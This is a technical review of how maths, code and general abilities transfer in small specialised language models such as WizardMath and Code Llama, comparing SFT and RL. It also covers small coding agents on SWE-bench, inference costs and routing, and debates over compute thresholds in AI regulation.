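Training on one kind of maths problem usually improves a small model at other written maths, as long as the new problems aren't much harder or more abstract. Transfer between maths and other abilities is much less reliable. Code Llama 7B rivals Llama 2 70B at Python but solves only 13% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, compared with about 57% for Llama 2 70B. Some maths specialists have become worse at programming and following simple instructions. How much worse they get seems to depend on the training method.

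### Other maths exams

The revised *WizardMath* reports scores on seven maths tests that the team did not use to create its training questions. The tests range from school word problems to university maths. The table shows the scores on four of them and the average of all seven. The gaokao is China's university entrance exam, and MathScale is another maths specialist built on Llama 2 7B.

| Model | Math23k (school problems) | SAT | Gaokao | College maths | Average of seven |
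|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.8% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| MetaMath 7B | 44.0% | 36.2% | 5.1% | 9.4% | 21.9% |
| MathScale 7B | 59.0% | 57.8% | 12.6% | 20.9% | 35.3% |
| WizardMath 7B, revised paper | 67.3% | 62.7% | 18.7% | 21.2% | 40.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.5% | 55.8% | 15.3% | 21.6% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4 | 76.5% | 68.6% | 28.2% | 24.4% | 49.5% |

On the seven tests other than GSM8K and MATH, WizardMath 7B beat GPT-3.5 on five and trailed GPT-4, its teacher, on all seven. This is good evidence that it learned more than how to answer GSM8K and MATH questions. But the team's contamination filter compared the training questions only with GSM8K and MATH, so some close matches to the other seven tests may have remained in the training data.

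The rise from 4.6% to 40.7% probably exaggerates how much maths the model learned. Llama 2 13B averages 4.7% on the same exams, almost the same as the 7B model, although it scores about twice as high on GSM8K (28.7% against 14.6%). Both untuned models may have failed to give answers in the expected format, which would hide the difference in their ability. The comparison also leaves out Llama 2 70B, so it can't show whether WizardMath 7B's lead over that model extends to these exams.

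GSM8K scores are a poor guide to results on the seven tests. MetaMath 7B and MathScale 7B score almost the same on GSM8K, at 66.5% and 66.3%, but MathScale's average on the seven tests is 13 points higher. MathScale also scores 11 points higher on MATH, which covers more subjects and harder problems.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested Xwin-Math 70B on a 33-problem Hungarian national high-school exam, which people marked by hand. Except for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the models in the table below are all versions of Xwin-Math 70B with different training data.

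| Model | Exam score |
|---|---|
| 480,000 examples modelled on GSM8K | 22% |
| 120,000 examples modelled on MATH | 51% |
| 480,000 examples modelled on MATH | 59% |
| 240,000 examples of each kind | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 68% |

The same amount of training therefore produced either a weak model or a fairly strong one, depending on the training problems. On a test of only 33 problems, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so the 6-point advantage of the mixed data could easily be due to chance. The 37-point gap between the GSM8K-style and MATH-style versions is more than three standard errors.

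Training on GSM8K-style problems transferred to other easy problems. It helped more than MATH-style training did on SVAMP and ASDiv, two sets of elementary word problems. Models trained on MATH-style problems did fairly well on GSM8K, while those trained on GSM8K-style problems did much worse on MATH. Skills seem to transfer more easily to problems of similar or lower difficulty than to harder ones. This makes sense because competition problems often involve the simple arithmetic that GSM8K tests, but GSM8K problems never require trigonometry or proofs about prime numbers.

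### Formal proof outside the familiar areas

Models specialised in formal proof also transfer unevenly between areas of maths. In *MathlibLemma*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested models on 4,028 small facts that mathematicians use without comment but that are missing from Mathlib, the main maths library for the proof language Lean. One such fact is that two random variables have the same variance if they are equal with probability 1. Each model wrote a proof and then had two chances to repair it using Lean's error messages.

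| Model | Foundational | Applied | Abstract | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 32B | 27.4% | 11.2% | 8.2% | 17.7% |
| Kimina-Prover 72B | 13.9% | 7.6% | 8.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 18.9% | 12.0% | 14.2% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 22.4% | 15.3% | 18.6% | 19.4% |

Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialist trained on Mathlib, beat GPT-5.1 on foundational topics such as real analysis and matrices. On abstract topics such as category theory and algebraic topology, it proved fewer than half as many statements as GPT-5.1 did with a low level of reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 often failed by citing theorems that don't exist in Mathlib. Goedel rarely made this mistake, but it couldn't construct the deeper arguments that abstract statements required.

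Kimina-Prover learned from competition problems through reinforcement learning. It did worse than Goedel overall despite having more than twice as many parameters, so skill at competition proofs evidently doesn't transfer fully to proving the routine facts in a library.

GPT-5.1 also generated the statements for this test, which may have favoured it. That is less likely to explain why Goedel led in one area and trailed in another, since GPT-5.1 wrote the statements in both. Experts proved 78% of a sample of 138 statements that every model had failed to prove, so false statements don't explain the low scores.

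### Harder programming problems

The harder programming problems in APPS have longer and less direct descriptions than those in HumanEval and MBPP. Rozière and colleagues gave each Code Llama model two solved examples and five tries per problem.

| Model | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 10.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Code Llama - Python 7B | 12.7% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
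| Code Llama 13B | 23.7% | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| Code Llama - Python 13B | 26.3% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| Code Llama 34B | 32.8% | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| Code Llama - Python 34B | 28.9% | 7.8% | 3.5% |

Rozière and colleagues write that the Python models did slightly worse on introductory and interview problems and clearly better on competition problems. They suggest that understanding the description is often the main difficulty at the two easier levels. But their table shows this pattern only for the 34B model. The 7B and 13B Python models beat the plain versions at all three levels, and still did with 10 and 100 tries. So the extra Python training also helped the 7B model on harder problems.

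The 7B Python model solved 38.4% of HumanEval problems on the first try but only 12.7% of introductory APPS problems in five tries. The paper gives no APPS scores for Llama 2, so these results don't show whether the model would keep its narrow lead over Llama 2 70B on harder problems.

APPS scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Code Llama - Instruct 7B solved 12.9% of the introductory problems when the prompt included two solved examples, and 24.9% when the prompt instead explained how the program should read its input. The same change lowered the 34B version's score from 31.6% to 19.8%, below the 7B model's. The larger models' advantage in the table above may therefore depend partly on the solved examples.

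### From code to maths

Programming and maths both require a model to break a problem into steps, so training on one might be expected to help with the other. For Code Llama it did not. These are the GSM8K scores that Rozière and colleagues report:

| Size | Llama 2 | Code Llama | Code Llama - Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 14.7% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| 13B | 24.2% | 20.8% | 22.1% |
| 34B | 42.2% | 32.7% | 34.4% |
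| 70B | 56.5% | | |

Code training lowered the maths score at every size shown. The 7B model's loss of 1.7 points is only about 1.3 standard errors, but the 34B model's loss of 9.5 points is about 5 standard errors. The 34B model started with a higher score and lost a larger share of it (23%, compared with 12% for the 7B model). Additional training on Python did not lower scores further.

Code Llama's training on code weakened its maths, a clear case of forgetting, in which later training reduces an earlier ability. The small share of ordinary text in that training was not enough to prevent this. Maths and coding are therefore at least partly separate skills.

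In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied how code and maths interact when a model learns both from the start. They pretrained models on a collection of about 10 trillion tokens. In some runs they removed either the code or the maths and replaced it with more text from every other category, so the total amount of training stayed the same.

Including code lowered performance on maths tests by about 14% overall. The drop was larger on hard tests such as MATH than on GSM8K. Maths text raised scores on competitive programming by up to 37% but lowered scores on tests of reasoning about code by up to 17%.

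These results measure the effect of dividing a fixed amount of training between subjects, which is different from forgetting. Zhao and colleagues replaced the code they removed partly with more maths, so some of the improvement in maths may come from the extra maths training. Their results don't mean that adding code to an otherwise unchanged training set would make a model worse at maths.

Zhao and colleagues counted only programs without comments or explanations as code, and kept mixtures of code and ordinary language in every training run. Earlier studies that treated all code as one category had found that it improved reasoning. Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, got their best results when code made up about a quarter of the training text. Zhao and colleagues argue that much of this benefit came from worked explanations that combine code, language and maths, rather than from the programs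 themselves.

Fine-tuning on maths also fails to transfer to programming, and vice versa. Hassid and colleagues tested their models on the subject they had not been fine-tuned on. The models without pretraining did badly, as expected, since they had never seen that subject, but the fully pretrained models failed in a similar way.

Hassid and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and did not test models tuned on both subjects at once. Their result therefore applies to heavy SFT on a single subject, and reinforcement learning may have different effects.

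### General abilities of the 2023 specialists

*Mastering Text, Code and Math Simultaneously via Fusing Highly Specialized Language Models* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three 13B models built on Llama 2: UltraLM-2, a general conversational model; Code Llama - Instruct, a programming specialist; and the first version of WizardMath, from August 2023. The "text" score averages results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to general requests with another model's.

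| Model | Text | HumanEval | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraLM-2 13B | 71.0% | 25.6% | 25.1% | 4.5% |
| Code Llama - Instruct 13B | 63.1% | 48.8% | 23.1% | 6.2% |
| WizardMath 13B | 39.2% | 11.0% | 56.2% | 12.2% |

WizardMath scored more than twice as high as the conversational model, UltraLM-2, on GSM8K, but less than half as high on HumanEval and 32 points lower on text. Code Llama - Instruct scored only 8 points below UltraLM-2 on text. Meta had trained Code Llama - Instruct on a large collection of general conversations, while almost all of WizardMath's fine-tuning data was maths.

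UltraLM-2 had its own extra training, so comparing it with WizardMath doesn't by itself show that WizardMath lost any ability. The base model, Llama 2 13B, is a better reference point. Rozière and colleagues measured it at 20.1% on HumanEval, 9 points above WizardMath. That gap is about 2.3 standard errors, so maths training probably reduced WizardMath's programming ability, though the two teams used different prompts.

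Ding and colleagues also used MT-Bench, which scores conversational answers out of 10. WizardMath scored 6.0 overall, below UltraLM-2's 6.6 but above Code Llama's 5.2. It scored 9.1 on humanities questions but only 4.7 on extracting information from a text. WizardMath could still converse well on some subjects, despite its low text score in the table.

On MT-Bench's coding questions, UltraLM-2 scored 4.0 and Code Llama 3.4, even though Code Llama scored nearly twice as high as UltraLM-2 on HumanEval. MT-Bench has only ten questions in each category, so a different set could easily change the order. Still, completing a short Python function is a different task from helping someone with a programming question.

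### Testing transfer in more than 20 models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) carried out a broader study in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They tested more than 20 open models whose developers had tuned them for reasoning, and compared each with its base model on three groups of four tests:

- **Maths:** MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench.
- **Other reasoning:** programming, graduate-level science, planning and medical questions.
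- **Non-reasoning:** following instructions, answering questions in a conversation, common sense about time, and detecting invented facts.

To measure transfer, they defined a Transferability Index. They first calculated the average relative gain in each group g:

ΔR_g = (1/n) Σ (R_model − R_base) / R_base,

where n is the number of tests in the group, R_model is the tuned model's score on a test and R_base is its base model's score. The index divides the gain in another group by the gain in maths:

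TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_maths.

A model that improves by 50% in maths has a non-reasoning index of 20 if it also improves by 10% in non-reasoning tasks, and −20 if it gets 10% worse at them.

Models tuned with RL consistently had higher indices than those tuned with SFT, many of which had a negative index for non-reasoning tasks. Size and design predicted transfer less consistently. But the models also differed in their training data and base models, so this part of the study can't establish that the training method caused the difference.

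### The same maths problems with two training methods

Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base and about 47,000 maths problems. For SFT, a 32B teacher model from the same family wrote solutions, and the researchers kept those with correct final answers. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded the 14B model for correct answers. Both training sets contained only maths.

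| Test | Before tuning | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 27.9% | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
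| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| HaluEval (detecting invented facts) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

SFT and RL gave similar results on AIME 2024 and MATH-500. Outside maths, SFT lowered the programming score by 8 points and the instruction-following score by 27. RL raised the programming score by 11 points and left the instruction-following score almost unchanged. RL improved every score in the table, although its training used only maths problems.

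This result is the main evidence that maths training can help with programming. It is consistent with the failures that Hassid and colleagues found, because they used only SFT. Together, the two studies suggest that the choice between SFT and RL affects transfer more than the similarity between the old and new subjects does.

Some of the losses after SFT probably reflect a change in how the model answers rather than lost knowledge. HaluEval questions need a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would score about 50%. The SFT model scored 2.3%, which suggests that it usually failed to give an answer the marking program could read. This is still a failure for a user who needs a short, direct answer, but it may be much easier to fix than lost knowledge.

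The same problem can exaggerate gains. After maths training, the model's score on ACPBench, which tests planning, rose from 10.7% to more than 65%. This is probably because the untuned model often failed to answer in the expected form and all the tuned versions learned to finish with a clear answer. Maths training seems unlikely to have taught the model that much about planning.

### Why the index can mislead

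The Transferability Index becomes unstable when a model improves only slightly at maths, because it divides by the maths gain. This happens with a second SFT version in the same experiment, for which the teacher wrote short solutions without its usual long reasoning. The table gives the average relative gains and indices, calculated from the individual scores.

| | SFT, long solutions | SFT, short solutions | RL |
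|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in maths | +157% | +18% | +176% |
| Gain in other reasoning | +135% | +134% | +148% |
| Gain in non-reasoning | −65% | −45% | +52% |
| Index for other reasoning | 86 | 742 | 84 |
| Index for non-reasoning | −41 | −250 | 29 |

The two SFT versions improved by almost the same amount in other reasoning, but the version with short solutions has an index nearly nine times as high. It also lost less of its non-reasoning ability, yet its non-reasoning index is six times worse. Both of its indices are distorted because it improved so little at maths.

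Relative gains also give too much weight to tests with low starting scores. ACPBench accounts for all of the apparent gain in other reasoning after SFT. Without it, the index for the version with long solutions falls from 86 to about −1, and the index for RL falls from 84 to 15. Similarly, CoQA accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total relative gain in the non-reasoning index for RL because its score rose from a base of only 10%.

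Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives the RL model's average for other reasoning as 60.0%, but the four scores average 51.0%. Its indices for other reasoning are 68.6 for SFT with long solutions and 79.6 for RL, compared with 86 and 84 in the calculation above. The individual scores are therefore a better basis for comparing the methods, and RL did better than SFT on almost all of them.

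### Why RL changes less

SFT trains a model to copy its teacher's style as well as its mathematics. RL only makes some of the model's own solutions more likely than others, so it can improve the model's answers without making it write in an unfamiliar style.

Huan and colleagues used KL divergence, a standard measure, to compare how far each method moved the model's token probabilities from those of the base model. For the SFT version trained on short solutions, the divergence was 0.372 on MATH-500, about 4 times the RL model's 0.084. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, it was 0.283, about 15 times the RL model's 0.019. RL changed the model very little on instruction following, which was unrelated to its training.

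In one example, each model had to write an email telling a manager that the writer was quitting, with the title in double angle brackets. The researchers then checked how the base model would have ranked each token that the tuned model chose. Only 14 tokens in the RL model's answer had changed rank, and several were relevant to the task, such as "formally" and the brackets. In the SFT model's answer, 158 tokens had changed, including many repetitions of "Wait" and "Alternatively". The SFT model had learned to reason at length about maths and did the same when writing a simple email. Part of the difference arose because its answer was longer and so had more tokens that could change.

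The researchers' measurements of the models' internal states are less convincing as an explanation. On non-reasoning tasks, the internal states shifted by an average of 38.2 after SFT with long solutions and 36.9 after RL. These shifts are nearly equal, although SFT greatly reduced scores on those tasks and RL raised them. Changes in what the models write match the test results more closely.

The experiment used one base model, one size and one set of problems, and the SFT data contained none of the general examples that developers often include to prevent this kind of damage. The results show what happens when SFT uses only maths, which is close to how developers trained the 2023 maths specialists. They don't show that RL would preserve other abilities equally well in a 7B model, or that it could restore abilities already lost during SFT.

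### Ways to keep other abilities

The simplest remedy is to include general data during specialised training. For Code Llama - Instruct, Rozière and colleagues added samples from the earlier code collection (6% of the training data) and from ordinary text (2%) to help the model retain what it had already learned. They report that it remained about as helpful as Llama 2-Chat on general requests. But they measured this with the scoring model Meta had built for Llama 2-Chat, and warn against relying too much on the result.

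Training on a mixture of subjects usually makes a model slightly worse in some areas. Ding and colleagues tuned Llama 2 13B on conversation, code and maths together, with about 100,000 examples of each. Compared with a version tuned only on conversation, the mixed-data model did 3.9% worse on text but 10.4% better on code and 9.4% better on maths.

Adding general data after specialisation is riskier. When Ding and colleagues tuned the three 13B models further on the same mixture, WizardMath gained 15.8 points on HumanEval but lost some of its mathematical ability. Code Llama got worse on every test, including programming. The researchers suspect the new examples differed so much from Code Llama's long code training that they disrupted what it had learned. Developers who want a broad model therefore seem better off mixing the data from the start than adding general data to a specialist later.

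Ding and colleagues proposed combining the specialists instead. In their system, UltraFuser, all three 13B models process the text and each gives a score to every possible next token. A small network then decides how much weight each model should have:

o = w_text × o_text + w_code × o_code + w_maths × o_maths,

where each o on the right is one model's set of scores and the weights add up to 1. The weights can change at every token, so the code model can have more influence during a line of Python and less in the explanation that follows.

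Training began with the weighting network alone, because its early mistakes could have damaged the specialists. The whole system was then trained on equal amounts of text, code and maths. On programming problems, the code model had an average weight of 0.59. On maths problems, its average weight was 0.39, almost as high as the maths model's 0.43.

UltraFuser scored 73.5% on text, 53.0% on HumanEval, 54.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on MATH. It roughly matched or slightly beat the best specialist in each subject. But it has 39 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, so it loses much of the efficiency that made small specialists attractive. Some of its gains may come from the extra training on answers written by GPT-4.

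Zhao and colleagues reduced the conflict between maths and code without adding parameters. They kept the total amount of maths text the same but increased the share with clearly structured, multi-step reasoning. Scores on difficult maths problems rose substantially, while programming scores fell by only about 1%. Better examples can therefore improve a model at one subject without taking training time away from others.

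## Use outside benchmarks: software work, cost and regulation

Coding agents built on 7B and 8B models can now fix nearly half of the real software bugs in a standard benchmark, while a leading general model fixes about 85%. Small specialised models are better suited to narrow, repetitive work. Even there, long answers, maintenance and choosing a model for each request can offset much of the savings.

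### Fixing bugs in real software

A coding agent is a language model with tools for searching files, editing them and running commands. The model selects an action, receives the result and selects the next action, often dozens of times. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on 500 real problem reports from public Python projects. The agent gets the report and the whole code base, and its changes have to pass the project's tests.

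The scores below for 7B and 8B agents come from *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026), *SWE-MeM* (2026) and *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026).

| Agent | Size | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 7B | 10.6% |
| Lingma SWE-GPT (October 2024) | 7B | 18.2% |
| SWE-Mirror | 7B | 22.8% |
| SERA | 8B | 31.7% |
| Klear-Agent | 8B | 39.4% |
| SWE-Lego | 8B | 42.2% |
| SWE-Zero | 7B | 46.8% |

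SWE-Gym, SWE-Mirror and SWE-Zero all started from versions of the same code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so model size does not explain the 36-point gap between the lowest and highest scores. Later training probably explains most of it. SWE-Gym also had a limit of 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the limit for the other two.

Large general models are still far ahead. *SWE-Touch* (2026) reports 85.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 38 percentage points more than SWE-Zero. According to *SWE-Master* (2026), the tools around a model strongly affect its results, so scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. For example, Qwen3-Coder-480B scores 57.2% in *SWE-Touch* and 67.6% in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026).

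Comparisons under the same tools are more reliable. In each row of this table, both models used the same ones.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingma SWE-GPT | 7B: 18.2% | 72B: 28.8% | 10.6 points |
| SWE-Lego | 8B: 42.2% | 32B: 52.6% | 10.4 points |
| SWE-MeM, SFT only | 4B: 41.6% | 30B: 58.8% | 17.2 points |
| SWE-TRACE | 4B: 38.9% | 30B: 63.5% | 24.6 points |
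| Qwen3-Coder | 30B: 51.4% | 480B: 67.6% | 16.2 points |

*SWE-TRACE* (2026) also reports scores for general models using the same tools as its own model. Its 4B specialist beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 38.9% to 26.0%, but OpenAI's o3 scored 58.4% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 74.2%. So a small specialist can beat a general model 30 times its size at repairing software, if the larger model is weak at that task.

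### Why repository work may favour size

A HumanEval problem specifies exactly what to write and where. A bug report may only describe a symptom, such as a wrong date on a page, and the agent has to find which of hundreds of files causes it. Knowing how similar projects are organised should help, and a larger model can store more of that knowledge.

Software tasks also take many steps. The models in *SWE-Touch* averaged between 25 and 63 steps per problem and used roughly 0.4 to 1.4 million tokens. As in a long maths solution, small differences in reliability compound. If 30 steps all have to go right, 99% accuracy per step gives a 74% chance of success, and 98% gives 55%. Real agents can notice mistakes and go back, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

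Some evidence suggests that stored knowledge matters. The larger SWE-TRACE model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, fewer than the 4B model does. It still scored 25 points higher, so extra computation per token can't be the reason. Differences in the base models' earlier training could explain part of the gap. *SWE-TRACE* also reports that a method using more computation at test time added 7.7 points for the 30B model and only 1.8 for the 4B.

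The problem of long contexts seems easier to fix. *SWE-MeM* trained a 4B agent to manage its own memory as it worked. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the agent scored 43.4%, about the same as SWE-Lego 8B with 128,000. But the 30B version of SWE-MeM scored far higher under the same 32,000-token limit, so context length explains little of the gap between the 4B and 30B versions.

The advantage of size also grows on some harder tests. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Qwen3-Coder 30B's score was 76% of the 480B version's on SWE-bench Verified, 70% on the harder SWE-bench Pro, and 48% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Yet Qwen3.6 27B, a newer general model, beat the 480B code specialist on all three, by 9, 13 and 20 points, so its newer generation made up for its much smaller size and lack of specialisation.

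There is little evidence about how models handle unclear requests. SWE-bench Verified contains only problems with a confirmed solution, so it probably leaves out the vaguest requests. *SWE-Touch* comes closer to testing them by having a simulated user change the code while the agent is working. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 1.8 points and Qwen3-Coder-480B's fell by 16.5. Both are large models, so size alone doesn't prevent this kind of loss.

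None of these scores separates finding the right file from repairing it. A simple experiment would be to tell models of several sizes which file to change and see how much the gap shrinks.

### Small tuned models in practice

*When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026) collects examples of small models that do one job well. O'Reilly, which sells technical training, republished the article in August. One 4B model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some search tests, and another runs terminal commands for a larger model without lowering the quality of its work. The Docling models, which start at 258 million parameters, extract text from PDF files. These examples show that narrow tuning works in areas other than maths and code, but they are a selection of successes, and several are benchmark results.

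Rosenblat recommends low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + BA,

where B and A are thin matrices that share a short side of length r. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and r = 8, the addition has 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. A server can keep one base model in memory and swap these small additions for different customers or tasks.

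LoRA Land, a 2024 report from the fine-tuning company Predibase, tested 310 models fine-tuned this way, covering ten base models and 31 tasks. On average they outscored GPT-4 by 10 points, though GPT-4 still did better on some broader tasks, including Python programming. *Small Fine-tuned Models are All You Need*, a post from Oumi, a company that offers model-training tools, reports that each model was trained for 2,500 updates of 16 examples, and that generated text was scored by how many short word sequences it shared with a reference answer. This scoring favours models that have learned the style of the reference answers, much as practice on GSM8K-type problems favoured the maths specialists of 2023.

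Companies have started to release their own models. Forrester's *The Market Is Finally Making Fine Tuned Models Happen* lists a legal model from Thomson Reuters and an insurance model from Travelers, among others. Forrester sells advice to such companies, and a product launch doesn't show that a model works better than a general one.

Many developers do not fine-tune their models. Andrew Ng, whose company DeepLearning.AI sells AI courses, writes in the newsletter *Compact Vision-Language with Open Weights, Faster Learning, Diffusion in Few Steps* that the vast majority of his teams' applications use no fine-tuning, although it is critical for a few. Rosenblat also considers a general model the sensible choice while a company is still working out what it needs.

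Speed can be the deciding factor in choosing a model. The specialised models that Kier and colleagues built for the Pharo programming language have to suggest code while a programmer is typing, so a slow suggestion is useless however good it is.

### Can small models do most of an agent's work?

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue that small models are capable enough for many of the tasks AI agents perform. The paper comes from NVIDIA, which sells the processors that run both small and large models. It counts a model as small if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters.

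Belcak and colleagues argue that small models suit agents, which use a language model for a few repeated jobs, such as reading a command or filling in a form for another program. Developers write long prompts to confine a general model to these jobs, leaving most of its abilities unused. The jobs also require an exact output format, which a small model can learn through tuning. Because an agent makes a separate request for each step, it can send easy steps to a small model and hard ones to a large one. Records of past requests supply the training data, and Belcak and colleagues suggest that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough.

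"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that small specialists could reliably handle about 60% of the requests in MetaGPT, an agent that imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle. These figures are judgements from reading how each agent works, not measurements. For MetaGPT, the paper predicts that small models could write routine code but would need more training for debugging and overall program design. Those harder steps may decide whether the software works, so the requests that small models can handle could account for much less than 60% of the value.

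The main objection they consider is that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. They reply that scaling laws don't account for fine-tuning, that small models are cheap enough to run that they can reason for longer, and that agents break problems into simple parts anyway. The last reply assumes the problem has already been divided correctly, which can be the hardest part of dealing with a bug report. The SWE-bench results fit the objection better than the replies, because the larger model stayed ahead even when both sizes had the same specialised training.

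*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) takes a more limited version of the same position, recommending small models by default and a large one for long documents, difficult reasoning and judgements that affect safety.

### The cost of a long answer

Belcak and colleagues put the cost of running a 7B model at a tenth to a thirtieth of that of a 70B to 175B model. That comparison holds for answers of the same length, and small reasoning models often write much longer ones. At two operations per parameter per token:

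| Model | Tokens written | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,000 | 1.4 × 10^13 |
| 7B | 20,000 | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| 70B | 1,000 | 1.4 × 10^14 |

A 7B model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning needs twice as much computation as a 70B model that answers in 1,000. The two need the same amount of computation when the small model writes ten times as many tokens.

The simple rule also makes the small model look more efficient than it is, because it omits the computation needed to attend to earlier text, which grows with the length of the answer. With the dimensions of Llama 2 7B and 70B, attention adds about 37% to the computation for the small model's long answer and 1% to that for the large model's short one, so the ratio of small-model to large-model computation rises from 2 to about 2.7.

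Long answers are also slow. To write each token for a single user, the processor has to read every parameter from memory, which takes up 14 gigabytes for a 7B model. A card that reads 1,000 gigabytes a second would need at least 280 seconds to write 20,000 tokens. The small model still has the advantage of fitting on one card, which matters to anyone who wants to keep private data on their own machine.

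### Training, upkeep and routing

A specialised model saves computation overall only after it has answered enough questions to offset its extra training. If both models write 1,000 tokens per answer, the 7B model uses about 1.3 × 10^14 fewer operations each time than the 70B model. Code Llama - Python's extra training took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, which roughly 200 million answers would offset. Tuning a LoRA model on 40,000 examples of 500 tokens takes at most about 8 × 10^17 operations, which fewer than 7,000 answers would offset. These figures exclude failed experiments, the teacher model and staff. For a small project, staff probably cost more than the computation.

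Belcak and colleagues recommend retraining specialist models regularly as users' needs change, and each new version needs testing. Meanwhile, general models keep improving for their size, so a specialist may not stay ahead long enough to justify the effort.

An idle processor also costs money. Belcak and colleagues accept that a specialist model's machines are harder to keep busy than those of a general model that serves everyone, and they consider the economic question unsettled. Sharing one base model among many LoRA specialists helps keep the machines busy. Code Llama and WizardMath 7B cannot share a base model this way because their training changed the whole model, so each needs its own space in memory.

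Something also has to decide which model gets each request. If a share s of requests goes to a 7B model, at a tenth of the cost, and the rest go to a 70B model, the average cost compared with using only the 70B model is

0.1s + (1 − s) = 1 − 0.9s.

Belcak and colleagues' estimates of 40%, 60% and 70% for the three agents give 0.64, 0.46 and 0.37. Perfect routing would therefore save between 36% and 63% of the computation, rather than 90%. A less reliable router would save less, because the large model would have to redo some hard requests that went to the small one first. It would also cause unnoticed errors if the small model returned plausible wrong answers.

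### Should regulation depend on training compute?

Some AI laws apply extra rules to models whose training took more than a set number of operations. Small models that perform like large ones are a problem for this approach because they can fall below the threshold.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. On one public leaderboard, the best score by a model of up to 13B parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Better data, distillation and longer reasoning improve a model while adding little or nothing to its training compute. Hooker recommends a threshold that changes with the models released each year, combined with other measures of risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* identifies Hooker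 as head of its research lab. Cohere sells language models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them.

The leaderboard is weaker evidence than it looks, because part of the rise probably came from developers training models for the tasks in such tests, as on GSM8K. Hooker's point about distillation is harder to dismiss. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also treats distillation as a gap in the rules, along with fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pretraining. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that a model trained below a threshold might match one above it by using more computation per answer, though the benefits eventually level off.

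Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds as a first filter. They agree that training compute is a crude measure of risk, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it without seeing the model, and small companies mostly fall below the threshold. Regulators would then test the models above the threshold and base safety measures on the results. Heim and Koessler think Hooker misjudges the purpose of thresholds, since existing laws mostly use them to decide which models need a closer look.

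They would count only pretraining, partly because later training is usually around 1% of the total. The largest share they knew of was 14%, apart from a small robotics model. Specialised models can be an exception, since Code Llama - Python's extra training was about 31% of Llama 2 7B's pretraining. Counting that extra training would make no difference here, because the total is still far below any current threshold.

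### The EU threshold and a 7B specialist

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

| Model | Training operations | Share of the EU threshold |
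|---|---|---|
| Limite 1B, before RL | 1.7 × 10^21 | 0.02% |
| Code Llama - Python 7B | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 8.4% |

Neither side of the 2023 comparison comes close to the threshold. A 7B model would need to train on about 240 trillion tokens to reach it, more than 13 times as many as the Qwen2.5 models did. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can have the same effect as 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Even a twentyfold increase would bring Llama 2 7B to the equivalent of only 1.7 × 10^24 floating-point operations.

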